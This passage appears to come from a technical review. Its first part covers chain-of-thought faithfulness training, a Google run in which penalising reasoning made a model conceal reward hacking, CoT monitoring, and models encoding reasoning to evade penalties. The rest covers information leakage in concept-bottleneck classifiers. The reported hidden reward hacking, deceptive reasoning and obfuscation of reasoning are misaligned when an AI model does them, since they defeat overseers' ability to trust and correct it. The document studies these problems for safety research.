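For evaluation, the researchers multiplied the lower and upper bounds on causal recall by the share of non-matching answers that the monitor did not flag. The table gives both resulting scores out of 100, with gpt-oss-120b as the monitor.

| Model | Before training | Copy's responses | Copy's predictions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.4–75.9 | 78.2–83.0 | 72.9–82.5 | 83.1–83.8 |
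| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.3–73.5 | 72.3–75.5 | 70.3–74.5 | 68.4–74.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 36.6–45.8 | 50.6–65.3 | 45.8–57.2 | 61.6–76.3 |

With two other monitors included, the upper score rose in all 27 combinations of method, model and monitor, and the lower score rose in 26. The size of the gain depended heavily on the monitor. Reinforcement learning raised Mistral's upper score by 31 points with gpt-oss-120b as the monitor, but by only 9 with Llama 3.3 70B. The training budgets differed, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. On individual tasks, the two scores could move in opposite directions. For Qwen3.5-4B on logic questions with a suggested answer, learning from the copy's predictions raised the upper score by 12 points and reduced the lower score by 6.

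Fu and colleagues don't claim that the reasoning became more faithful. One reason for caution is that their reward encourages the model to claim an influence that may not exist. The suggested answers in their training data are always correct, so a model can reach the same answer without using the suggestion. In one problem, someone spends two thirds of $150, and the prompt includes the suggested answer that $50 is left. A model that works out 50 by itself gets +4 if its reasoning cites the suggestion as a reason, and −2 if it doesn't.

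The evaluation would miss these false claims, because it counts false alarms only among answers that don't match the target. If a model cited the cue every time its answer matched the cue, and the monitor flagged every citation, both limits on causal recall would be 100%. Counterfactual Simulation Training is better protected against this, because a false claim of influence would lead the simulator to wrongly predict a different answer without the cue.

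### Whether the reward makes models rely on cues more

The reward table also gives a higher reward for following an influence and admitting it than for resisting it. The reinforcement learning method compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. Suppose two of four responses follow a suggestion and admit it, one follows it silently, and one ignores it. Their rewards are 4, 4, −2 and 0, which average 1.5. The response that ignored the suggestion is below average, so training makes it less likely, even though there was nothing wrong with its disclosure.

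This is harmless when the addition is a medical finding that should change the diagnosis. But other prompts ask for a deliberately wrong answer or a lie. One says that Brock broke the family treadmill and asks the model to make it sound as though he didn't. The model earns +4 for a lie that it openly plans in its reasoning and nothing for an honest reply.

The combined scores can't show whether reliance rose, because they depend on both how often the model relies on the cue and how open it is about doing so. In the example with 50 cued answers, suppose the model starts giving the cued answer 80 times in 100 and the monitor still flags 60% of those. The lower limit on causal recall rises from 33% to 47%, although the model is no more open than before. Anyone who uses such a reward should compare how often the model follows each kind of influence before and after training.

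In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, a product manager is launching a VPN app that supposedly protects privacy but collects user data, and the prompt says to put downloads first. Qwen3.5-9B promoted the app's privacy both before and after reinforcement learning. Before training, it claimed in its reasoning to refuse the deception. Afterward, it wrote that the instruction "overrides the ethical implications of the deception". The later reasoning is a better guide to the answer, but few developers would want to reward a model for that argument.

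Hase and Potts found a milder form of the problem and a way to control it. Reasoning can correct the simulator's prediction only if the simulator would have been wrong without it, which mostly happens when the cue changed the answer. The extra weight on helpful reasoning therefore also falls on answers that followed a cue. A weight above 5 can make the model follow cues more often. At 5, the rate stayed roughly constant in large models, and a lower weight could reduce it while still improving disclosure. Rewarding disclosure therefore doesn't have to make the model rely more on cues. In Fu and colleagues' table, changing the 0 to +4 would remove the advantage of following an influence, because a model that resisted it would get the same reward as one that followed it and admitted doing so.

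### Google's accidental penalty

Training can also make a model disclose less. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. These shortcuts are a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report on the model. The run was small and not part of any production model.

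During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was behaving better. If the solution features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Most of the 61% fall in vocabulary would then come from the model writing less, or less plainly, about hacks it still mentioned.

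In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty on the text caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. It is weaker evidence about the hacking itself, which might have increased without the penalty.

Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Other developers have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such incidents mislead developers about how well their current models behave. Some of the concealment could also pass to the next model if a developer starts its training with an affected model's reasoning.

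### The case for leaving reasoning ungraded

The strictest position is that developers should never train on a model's reasoning. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi argues that they should train only on the final output, not on the method that produced it or on any technique they use to inspect that method. Training against an inspection technique teaches the model to defeat it, and developers then can't see how the model reaches its output when they most need to.

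Experiments give this position some support. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Monitoring*, showed that GPT-4o could read a stronger model's reasoning and catch it cheating on coding tasks. When they built a monitor like this into the reward, light training produced more capable and better-behaved agents. But a model penalised in this way can also keep cheating while its reasoning reveals less about it. Fu and colleagues describe related experiments in which Skaf and colleagues penalised particular strings in the reasoning, and the models learned to encode the same content differently. In a coin-flip task, altering the encoded text still changed the answer, so the answer still depended on the less readable reasoning.

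If a developer penalises mentions of shortcuts, a model that takes one scores higher by hiding it. Rewarding reasoning that correctly predicts the model's behaviour has the opposite effect, because the model then scores higher by disclosing the shortcut. Counterfactual Simulation Training also checks the reasoning against the model's actual answer to the partner question, so reasoning that only sounds candid earns no reward. Fu and colleagues' reward uses a judge that reads the reasoning without this comparison, so it is easier to satisfy with a false confession.

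This reply is convincing for influences that a developer can add and remove, but much less so for a motive that nobody planted, because there is no partner question to check the reasoning against. The limited results on generic questions and dissuading cues suggest that openness learned from planted cues may not extend to such motives. Training also makes the test less informative. Once a model has learned to write "I will defer to the professor" whenever a professor appears, writing it is weak evidence of how open the model is in general.

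Leaving the reasoning ungraded doesn't guarantee that it stays honest either. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes how pressure on the output can also affect the reasoning. Because a model writes its output after its reasoning, innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking output more likely, and a reward for the output reinforces both. The experiments trained a small Qwen model on text puzzles while discouraging certain features of its output, such as a particular word. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by analysing incentives. If breaking a rule brings more reward than keeping it, even after penalties for getting caught, training can favour reasoning in which the model convinces itself to break the rule, even though the reasoning itself is never graded.

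So a developer chooses between known pressures on the text and pressures it hasn't measured. A developer who does reward disclosure can keep some cues out of training, as Hase and Potts did, and test the result with monitors not used in training, as Fu and colleagues did. But the held-out cues still resemble the ones used in training. A harder test would be to look for misbehaviour visible in the model's actions, as Google did with features of a model's solutions, and count how often the reasoning mentions it.

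## How information leaks past a concept bottleneck, and what closing the leak costs

With a text bottleneck, a model answers from its reasoning alone, but that reasoning may carry information that a reader can't see. Since 2021, researchers have measured such leaks in image classifiers that pass all their information about a picture through a layer of human-named concepts. The pictures usually come with labels for the true concepts, so researchers can compare what the layer contains with what it should contain, which is much harder to do for a page of reasoning.

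### A bird classifier with named concepts

Koh and colleagues set out the current form of the concept bottleneck model in 2020. Such models are commonly tested on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. People have marked attributes such as wing colour and beak shape in the photographs, and researchers usually keep 112 of these attributes as the concepts. A first network, the concept predictor, takes a photograph and gives each concept a score between 0 and 1, such as 0.97 for "black wings". A second and usually much smaller network, the classifier, receives only the scores and predicts the species.

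Someone who notices that the wings are brown can lower the score for "black wings" and rerun the classifier. This works as intended only if the score carries no information except whether the wings are black.

Koh and colleagues described three ways to train the two networks. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) write them out as follows, with x as the photograph, c as the true concept labels and y as the species.

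- Independent training: the concept predictor learns to predict c from x, and the classifier learns to predict y from the true labels c.
- Sequential training: the concept predictor learns first, in the same way, and the classifier then learns to predict y from the predictor's scores.
- Joint training: both networks learn together by minimising λ · (concept loss) + (species loss).

The setting λ determines how much the concepts matter. At zero, the result is an ordinary network whose scores don't have to mean anything.

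### Two scores that read the same

Suppose two equally common species match in every labelled attribute and differ only in beak shape, which is unlabelled. A classifier given only the true concepts would do no better than chance at telling them apart. But the concept predictor could give "black wings" a score of 0.99 when the beak is hooked and 0.91 when it is straight. Both scores count as correct predictions of black wings, but the classifier can learn that a score above 0.95 means the species with the hooked beak.

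Joint training encourages this leak. Guessing between the two species gives a species loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and the leak brings that close to zero. Scoring half the birds at 0.91 instead of 0.99 raises the average concept loss by only about 0.04, so the leak lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 16. If the predictor used 0.99 and 0.999 instead, λ would have to be about 150 before the leak raised the total loss.

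This may be one reason stricter concept training doesn't solve the problem. Parisini and colleagues found that raising λ reduced leakage, but only down to a minimum above zero. Above a λ of about 10, training often failed, and the model either got worse at its task or leaked more.

They identify three further causes. The concepts may not cover everything the task needs, as with the missing beak. The classifier may be too simple for the real rule that connects concepts to answers. The scores may also be able to carry more information than a yes-or-no concept requires, as when a model passes them on as logits, which have no upper or lower limit, instead of as probabilities between 0 and 1. On one artificial dataset, a model of each type got about 99% of both the concepts and the answers right. When the researchers replaced the scores with the true concepts, the model that used probabilities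 did as well as a classifier trained on true concepts, while the model that used logits scored 30 points lower.

Parisini and colleagues also describe how a leak could affect cancer treatment. A model recommends treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the classifier's evidence of spread as well.

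### Leaks that nobody trained for

Margeloiu and colleagues reported leakage in jointly trained models in 2021. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found it with sequential training too, where training does not reward the concept predictor for leaking. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes their experiment. The model had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "this is a 4" and "this is a 5", but the data contained no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were therefore false for every picture, so the classifier should have been right about half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

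Lockhart and colleagues explain this geometrically. A simple concept predictor reduces each picture to a position along a line and converts that position into a score. Pictures that were far apart often remain apart on the line, even if they all fall on the "no" side. Scores of 0.01 and 0.04 both mean "not a 4", but they may come from pictures of different digits.

The researchers tested the explanation on artificial data made of four clusters of points, arranged so that knowing the concept gave no help with the answer. A classifier that used the concept predictor's scores was right 86% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers rounded each score to 0 or 1. The predictor had been trained only to predict concepts, with no pressure to help with the task, so a leak requires only that the classifier train on scores that happen to contain something useful.

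### Measuring a leak

Measuring accuracy can't detect a leak. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, with λ set to 0.1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. Both models predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When the true concepts replaced the predicted ones, the first model did as well as a classifier trained on true concepts, but the second scored 67 points lower because it had been getting its answers from something other than what the concepts mean.

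One way to measure the leak directly is to ask how much the scores ĉ reveal about the answer to someone who already knows the true concepts c. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define this as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is the remaining uncertainty about y. In the example with the beaks, the true concepts leave 0.69 nats of uncertainty about the species and the scores remove nearly all of it, so the leak is about 0.69.

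The leak can be estimated by training one model to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores together, then comparing their losses. In tests on artificial data with a controlled leak, the estimates generally fell as the leak got smaller. But they also depended on the type of model used, and some were negative, which is impossible for a real amount of information. A small or near-zero estimate is therefore weak evidence about whether a leak exists.

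Parisini and colleagues split the leak into two parts. *Concepts-task leakage* is extra information about the answer in the score for a single concept i:

CTLᵢ = max( 0, [ I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y) ] / H(y) ).

If the true label for "black wings" removes 10% of the uncertainty about the species and the learned score removes 14%, the leakage is 0.04. *Interconcept leakage* is extra information in one concept's score about another concept:

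ICLᵢⱼ = max( 0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)) ).

Interconcept leakage can help a model compensate for errors in its concept scores. If the score for "black wings" also reflects the colour of the tail, the classifier can still use the tail colour when the tail's own score is wrong. The researchers average both measures over all concepts.

Across eight datasets, concepts-task leakage correlated at 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy a model lost when it received true concepts, usually more strongly than interconcept leakage did. The concepts-task measure is calculated from one score at a time, so it would miss information that can only be read from two scores together.

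*Surplus accuracy* needs no estimate of information. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, adapt it from earlier work by Marconato and colleagues:

Λ = max( 0, accuracy of the model − accuracy of the best possible predictor from true concepts ).

One concept bottleneck model learned to recognise clothing from eight broad concepts such as "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, so even perfect concepts allow only 60.0% accuracy. The model reached 91.2%, and the extra 31 points must have come from a leak. But when the true concepts completely determine the answer, no model can exceed the accuracy they allow, so there are no extra points even if the concept scores leak heavily.

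The fourth measure, the *uncertainty reduction ratio*, looks for a particular attribute N that the researchers deliberately left out of the concepts. With C for the true concepts and Z for the numbers in the bottleneck, it is

URR = [ H(N | C) − H(N | C, Z) ] / H(N).

If uncertainty about the beak's shape is initially 0.69 nats, falls to 0.50 once the concepts are known, and falls to 0.36 once the bottleneck's contents are also known, the ratio is (0.50 − 0.36) / 0.69, or 20%. Unlike surplus accuracy, the ratio includes information that the classifier doesn't use. Calculating it requires labels for the hidden attribute, which a developer would rarely have outside an experiment.

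### Shuffling the concepts

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, November 2026) describes a more drastic test. It shuffles the concept labels among the training pictures, so that a photograph of a dog might have the concepts of a bus, and then retrains the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the picture or its category. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should therefore do no better than chance, which is 1% for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

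Park's own model scored 1.0%. It learns typical combinations of concepts, such as those of an all-black bird, and passes only yes-or-no concepts to the classifier. A plain model with yes-or-no concepts also scored 1.0%, and one that treats concepts as correlated scored 5.0%. But a *label-free* model, whose concept scores come from a general-purpose model that matches pictures with text, scored 65.3%. It scored 64.8% with its real concepts, so their meaning did not measurably improve its accuracy.

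Lockhart and colleagues' geometric explanation fits this result. The label-free model describes each picture with hundreds of continuous scores. Whatever the scores are supposed to represent, together they can preserve enough of the picture's structure to identify its category.

The test shows how much a bottleneck can carry when its concepts are meaningless. A model trained on real labels might leak less, because it also has to get the concepts right, so Park also inserted true concepts into models trained that way. The plain yes-or-no model's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 75.1% when all its concepts were correct, but the label-free model's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 61.2% after 50 corrections.

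*Measuring What Matters*, by Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), describes a test that doesn't require retraining. The researchers gave each model its own concept predictions, rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding doesn't change whether a concept counts as present or absent, so a model that uses only the meaning of its concepts should lose little accuracy. In one experiment, a label-free model identified types of cartoon robot from concepts that a language model had chosen. It was right 72.7% of the time on its own, and 64.1% after a perfect expert had corrected its concepts. Rounding the model's own concept predictions lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so the damage came from overwriting the leaked information, not from the corrections themselves.

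### Why rounding doesn't always end a leak

Rounding seems to stop the leak, because 0.91 and 0.99 both become 1 and the score for "black wings" no longer carries information about the beak. Researchers call a model with rounded concepts *hard* and one that passes on its unrounded scores *soft*. Lockhart and colleagues state that rounding prevents leakage completely, and in their version of the odd-or-even experiment it lowered accuracy from 67% to 50%.

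Mahinpei and colleagues disagree. They found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry more information about a set of pictures than one might expect, at least for simple pictures such as handwritten digits. One such concept divides the pictures into two groups, but eight can divide them into 256, which is more than enough to separate 200 bird species. A model with 112 concepts has far more possible patterns than it needs to do this.

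A hard model has to get some concepts wrong to leak information through those patterns. Suppose a bird's wings are so dark that they could count as brown or black. A jointly trained model could call them black when the beak is hooked and brown when it is straight. This lowers concept accuracy, whereas choosing between 0.91 and 0.99 does not, so we expect hard models to leak less. Makonnen and colleagues summarise Mahinpei and colleagues' result as showing that hard concepts also leak, but more weakly.

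Much of the disagreement comes from how the models are trained. When Parisini and colleagues write that hard models can't leak, they mean models with both rounded concepts and independent training. With independent training, the concept predictor isn't trained on the task, so nothing pushes it to encode extra information about the answer. The classifier is trained only on true concepts, so it doesn't learn to read such a code. The disagreement also depends on how leakage is defined. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as what soft concepts reveal about the answer beyond what hard ones do, which excludes anything leaked through the hard concepts themselves.

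Rounding also discards legitimate information about how sure the concept predictor is. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which uncertainty about a concept indicated one of the two answers. Accuracy was 99.7% with soft scores and 51.9% with rounded ones. They then ran the predictor many times with random units switched off, rounded the concept each time, and averaged the results. A clear concept gets nearly the same result on every run, while an uncertain one gets a mixture, so the average preserves the uncertainty. Averaging raised accuracy to 95.2%. On the four clusters, where any gain would have to come from a leak, the same method stayed at 50%.

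Rounding lowers some models' scores far more than others'. In Park's main experiments, where models had between 112 and 892 concepts, a hard model scored 0.3 points lower than a soft one on CUB, 0.8 points lower on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and 1.3 points lower on CIFAR-100. In other experiments with far fewer useful concepts, hard models lost up to 76 points.

### Adding a real bottleneck to the loss

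Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the standard training loss causes the leak because it requires the number for each concept to contain that concept but lets it contain other information too. In the worst case, the number for "black wings" could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the concept loss.

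Their *Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model* adds a third term:

loss = task loss + β · Σⱼ (concept loss)ⱼ + γ · Σⱼ (zⱼ − ẑⱼ)².

Here zⱼ is the number the network computes for concept j, and ẑⱼ is the value zⱼ would have if it depended only on the true concept. For a yes-or-no concept, ẑⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The settings β and γ weight the two concept terms.

The squared distance comes from a KL divergence between two distributions of zⱼ, one given the whole picture and the other given only the concept. If they are identical, the picture reveals nothing about zⱼ beyond what the concept does. For the researchers' normal distributions, the divergence reduces to the squared distance, apart from constants. They also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to zⱼ, which makes small remaining differences hard to detect.

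The scores 0.91 and 0.99 correspond to logits of about 2.3 and 4.6. Their penalties are γ(2.3 − 3)², or about 0.5γ, and γ(4.6 − 3)², or about 2.6γ. Both penalties are zero only when both birds' logits are 3, and then the classifier can't distinguish their beaks.

The new term also makes corrections easier to define. To tell an ordinary model that a bird has black wings, someone has to choose a score to insert, usually the 95th percentile of the model's scores, but if the model leaks, such a high score might also indicate a hooked beak. With the minimal model, they can insert 3, which is its value for black wings.

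### Leakage and accuracy on five datasets

The researchers tested the method on five image datasets, each time withholding some relevant attributes from the concepts. On MPI3D and Shapes3D, which contain artificial scenes, the task was to name an object's shape. The model's concepts covered 64 of 143 attributes on CIFAR-10, 12 of 27 attribute groups on CUB, and 20 of 85 attributes on AwA2, which contains 50 kinds of animal.

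In the table, leakage is the uncertainty reduction ratio for the withheld attributes that matter to the task. The minimal model's figures are for the largest γ the researchers tried on each dataset.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary (%) | Leakage, minimal (%) | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, minimal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
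| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

The models hardly got worse at predicting the concepts. Concept accuracy stayed at 84.8% on CIFAR-10 and fell by half a point on CUB and AwA2. All models predicted every concept correctly on the two artificial sets. The lost task accuracy must therefore come mainly from the information that the penalty removed. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this loss is not a flaw, since a model that uses only its concepts can't draw on information that the concepts don't contain.

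Some of the leaked information was useless for the task, and removing it did not reduce accuracy. The ordinary model's numbers also contained information about an object's vertical position on MPI3D (a ratio of 7.4%) and its orientation on Shapes3D (20.6%), although neither was relevant to the shape. The penalty reduced both ratios to zero even at the lowest γ, at which the model still got every answer right on Shapes3D.

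Even a very small leak of relevant information, however, could be enough to solve a whole task. On Shapes3D, the lowest γ cut leakage from 18.1% to 2.5%, while accuracy stayed at 100%. At the next setting, leakage was 0.2% and accuracy was 32.2%. The 2.5% leak had therefore still been supplying about two thirds of the correct answers, though it might have looked nearly closed. On MPI3D, accuracy fell more gradually, from 92.7% at 10.7% leakage to 46.0% at 6.7% leakage.

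The researchers also tested several other designs, including a concept embedding model, which gives each concept a list of numbers instead of one. Its leakage on MPI3D was 43.2%, higher than the 35.0% of an ordinary network with no concepts. An autoregressive hard model, which predicts its yes-or-no concepts one after another, had a leakage of 28.2%, the same as the ordinary concept model, but its accuracy was only 24.2%. Its internal numbers still contained the hidden information, but they were rounded before they reached the classifier, so the classifier could not use it. That is enough for someone who only wants the answer to depend on the concepts, but reading the internal numbers themselves requires the stricter method.

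Closing the leak made corrections more useful on CIFAR-10 and CUB. In ordinary models, correcting many concepts to their true values could increase the error. In minimal models, raising γ hardly changed the gain from a few corrections but increased the gain from many. Overall performance after corrections was still best at low and medium γ, so the strictest setting isn't necessarily best for this purpose.

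### Why MPI3D and CIFAR-10 came out so differently

On MPI3D, accuracy collapsed because the named concepts (the object's colour and size, the camera's height and the background colour) provide little information about the answer, which was the object's shape. Almudévar and colleagues withheld the object's horizontal position and filtered the pictures so that the position and the concepts together determined the shape. The ordinary model scored 99.9% because the position leaked through. Both kinds of hard model in the comparison scored 24.2%, so the minimal model's 24.9% is about the accuracy that the concepts alone allow.

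On CIFAR-10, 64 attributes describe most of what distinguishes an airplane from a cat, so limiting the model to them discarded much less useful information. But the ratio fell only 0.9 points, to 17.6%, so the leak stayed open, and the drop in accuracy from 73.8% to 70.5% doesn't measure the effect of closing it.

One reason is that the penalty was weaker on CIFAR-10, where the largest γ was 0.5, compared with 5 on MPI3D. Almudévar and colleagues also note that complete removal remains difficult for highly varied images, and suggest that the capacity of the image network matters. Their network for CIFAR-10 had only two convolutional layers.

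Wrong concepts probably contributed to the leak as well. At 84.8% accuracy, a model gets about 10 of its 64 concepts wrong for each picture, and which ones depends on the picture. If the model mistakes a cat for something with wheels, for example, the cat may have an unusual pose or background. The leakage measure compares the bottleneck with the true concepts, so it counts any information in these errors as leakage. Pulling each number towards 3 or −3 doesn't remove the errors. On MPI3D the model made no concept errors, so information couldn't leak this way.

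The hard models give a rough idea of how much accuracy fully closing the leak might lose on CIFAR-10. The autoregressive model scored 68.9%, about 5 points below the ordinary model. Another hard model, which treats the concepts as correlated, scored 62.3%, about 11 points below. These models could still pass some information through the concepts they get wrong, so the true loss might be larger.

### The price depends on what the concepts cover

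If a leak supplies everything that the concepts lack, closing it lowers accuracy to the level the concepts alone support. On MPI3D, that was a drop of about 76 points. The drop can be close to zero when the concepts contain everything the task needs.

In Kalampalikis and colleagues' clothing experiment, reducing leakage lowered accuracy only when the concepts were insufficient to identify every item. They limited which concepts could influence which answers, so that the classifier couldn't use the score for "shoes" to recognise a shirt. With the eight broad concepts, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 57.1%, which is below the 60.0% limit for the true concepts, though a small leak could still remain. They then added three concepts for the season in which people wear each item, which made the true concepts sufficient to identify every item. With all eleven, the restricted model scored 92.3% and the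 ordinary one 92.0% on the same pictures.

Naming the missing concepts is an alternative to accepting the loss, but someone has to know what is missing and label it. In Skirzyński and colleagues' robot experiment, it mattered whether a robot had flat or pointed feet. Their simulated annotators instead listed six specific foot types they had seen, out of ten that existed. After a perfect expert had corrected every listed concept, the model classified 92% of robots with familiar feet correctly, but only 77% of robots with unfamiliar feet. When the list included whether feet were flat or pointed, the accuracies were 93% and 91%. Nearly all of the loss fell on the 40% of robots whose feet the original concepts couldn't describe, which the average accuracy would have hidden.

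Designs that let extra information through didn't reliably avoid that loss. A probe could recover the shape of unfamiliar feet from a concept embedding model's internal values with 99% accuracy, but the model made little use of this information because it was encoded differently from what the model had learned to use for familiar feet. Even with every concept corrected, none of the four concept-based designs outperformed an ordinary network without concepts, which scored 88%.

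## Deciding whether a leak has to be closed

Closing a leak lowers accuracy when the named concepts don't cover everything the task needs, and they rarely do. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) therefore argues that designers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Labelling concepts is expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept that later tasks will need. Classifiers built on concept lists generated by language models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. Designers who accept only models without leaks may have to give up on concept models for most practical tasks.

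### When a leak is benign

By this argument, a leak is benign if correcting a concept still changes the answer as it should. The formal definition splits what the classifier receives into two parts. One is the part that someone overwrites when correcting a concept, such as the score for "black wings". The other is the *residual*, R, which a correction leaves alone. A benign leak meets two conditions:

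- *Sufficiency*: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual contains everything the picture X reveals about the answer Y beyond the true concepts C.
- *Localization*: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). C̄ᵢ is the part that a correction to concept i overwrites, and Ĉ₋ᵢ is what the model stores for the other concepts. Given everything else the classifier receives, C̄ᵢ should add as much about the answer as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

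If two species differ only in beak shape, and beak shape is not labelled, sufficiency means that the residual contains the beak shape. Localization can fail if the residual also contains wing colour, because the classifier could still use the old colour from the residual after someone corrects the score for "black wings".

Espinosa Zarlenga trains for these conditions with an *intervention loss*:

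L_int = the average of −ln P(correct answer | true concepts, residual).

Suppose a model gives a brown-winged bird a score of 0.9 for "black wings". The training step replaces 0.9 with 0, keeps the residual, and runs the classifier again. The loss is 1.61 if the classifier now gives the right species a probability of 0.2, and 0.22 if it gives 0.8. Training adds this loss, multiplied by a weight, to the usual losses for concepts and answers. The extra step requires one more pass through the classifier, and it lengthened training by 10% in one type of model.

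A short proof connects the loss to sufficiency. The lowest loss any classifier can reach is H(Y | C, R), which equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). The first term depends only on the data, so training can reduce the loss only by raising the second, which must be high for sufficiency. The proof assumes that the classifier is flexible enough and that corrections leave the residual unchanged.

The proof doesn't cover localization. A model could make the loss small by taking everything from the residual and ignoring the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that training rarely finds this solution because using the true concept is simpler than storing the same information a second time. One experiment supports this, using an ordinary network that had no reward for predicting concepts and overwriting 22 of its units with true concepts during training. The units came to track those concepts, with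 an average AUC of 81%, and correcting them improved the network's answers.

### A leaky model against a sealed one

The main experiment used the CUB bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. The leaky model was a *hybrid*, whose classifier received 500 unlabelled numbers along with the concept scores. The sealed model's classifier received only the scores and was trained on true concepts.

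The hybrid trained with the intervention loss identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for the sealed model. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%. After several corrections, the hybrid was also more accurate than the sealed model with every concept corrected. Without the intervention loss, correcting concepts hardly improved the accuracy of a hybrid of this size.

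Espinosa Zarlenga also checked whether the two classifiers used the concepts similarly by comparing the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid shared 4.31 of the five with the sealed model. Two sealed models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the intervention loss shared only 2.01 with the sealed model.

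This is good evidence that the hybrid uses its concepts much as a sealed model does, but weak evidence about how much it uses the other 500 numbers. Those numbers have no fixed range, so a small weight on a large number can matter more than a large weight on a score between 0 and 1, and many small weights can add up. The hybrid identified 26 more birds in every 100, so the unlabelled numbers clearly mattered.

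The side channel may have been mainly compensating for misread concepts, however, rather than supplying missing ones. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, also cut CUB to 22 concepts, and trained a linear classifier on the true concept labels. It reached 84.9% accuracy, because every photograph of a species has the same labels, and 22 labels are enough to tell most species apart. Most of the sealed model's errors therefore probably came from misreading concepts in the photographs, which the side channel helped the hybrid to overcome. A better concept predictor might have recovered some of the lost accuracy without a leak.

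The case for allowing a leak is stronger on AwA2, a set of animal pictures, when only 9 of its 85 concepts are used. A linear classifier given the true values of those concepts reached 76.2% accuracy, while Marcou and colleagues' model, which has a side channel, reached 91.8%.

### Correcting some concepts but not all

The intervention loss trains a model for the case in which someone has corrected every concept, but a model may have hundreds of concepts and its user may check only a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, studied what happens when only some concepts are corrected in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026).

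They first prove that a correction can do any amount of harm even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. In their counterexample, a concept C and a hidden factor U are each 0 or 1. With one choice of numbers, the right answer is C + 10U. The side channel stores 1 if U differs from the model's own concept score and 0 if they match, and the classifier works out U from this value and the concept score.

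Suppose C and U are both 1, so the right answer is 11, but the model scores the concept as 0. The side channel then contains 1. The classifier correctly infers that U is 1 and answers 10, which is off by 1. If someone then corrects the concept to 1, the side channel still contains 1, so the classifier infers that U is 0 and answers 1, which is off by 10. If the model misreads the concept once in 100 cases, correcting those errors raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1, although sufficiency falls short by only 0.056 nats.

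Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that the two conditions can't guarantee useful corrections, because the usefulness of a correction also depends on the classifier. The counterexample also doesn't show that the intervention loss fails, because that loss would penalise the wrong answers after correction and so favour a side channel that stores U directly.

To test the intervention loss itself, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from CUB's full list of 312 and trained hybrids on each set. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and compared the average loss at each stage with the loss before any correction. Without the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts made the answers worse on average. With it, correcting all 50 helped slightly, but 91.2% of the orders still included a stage that was worse than no correction.

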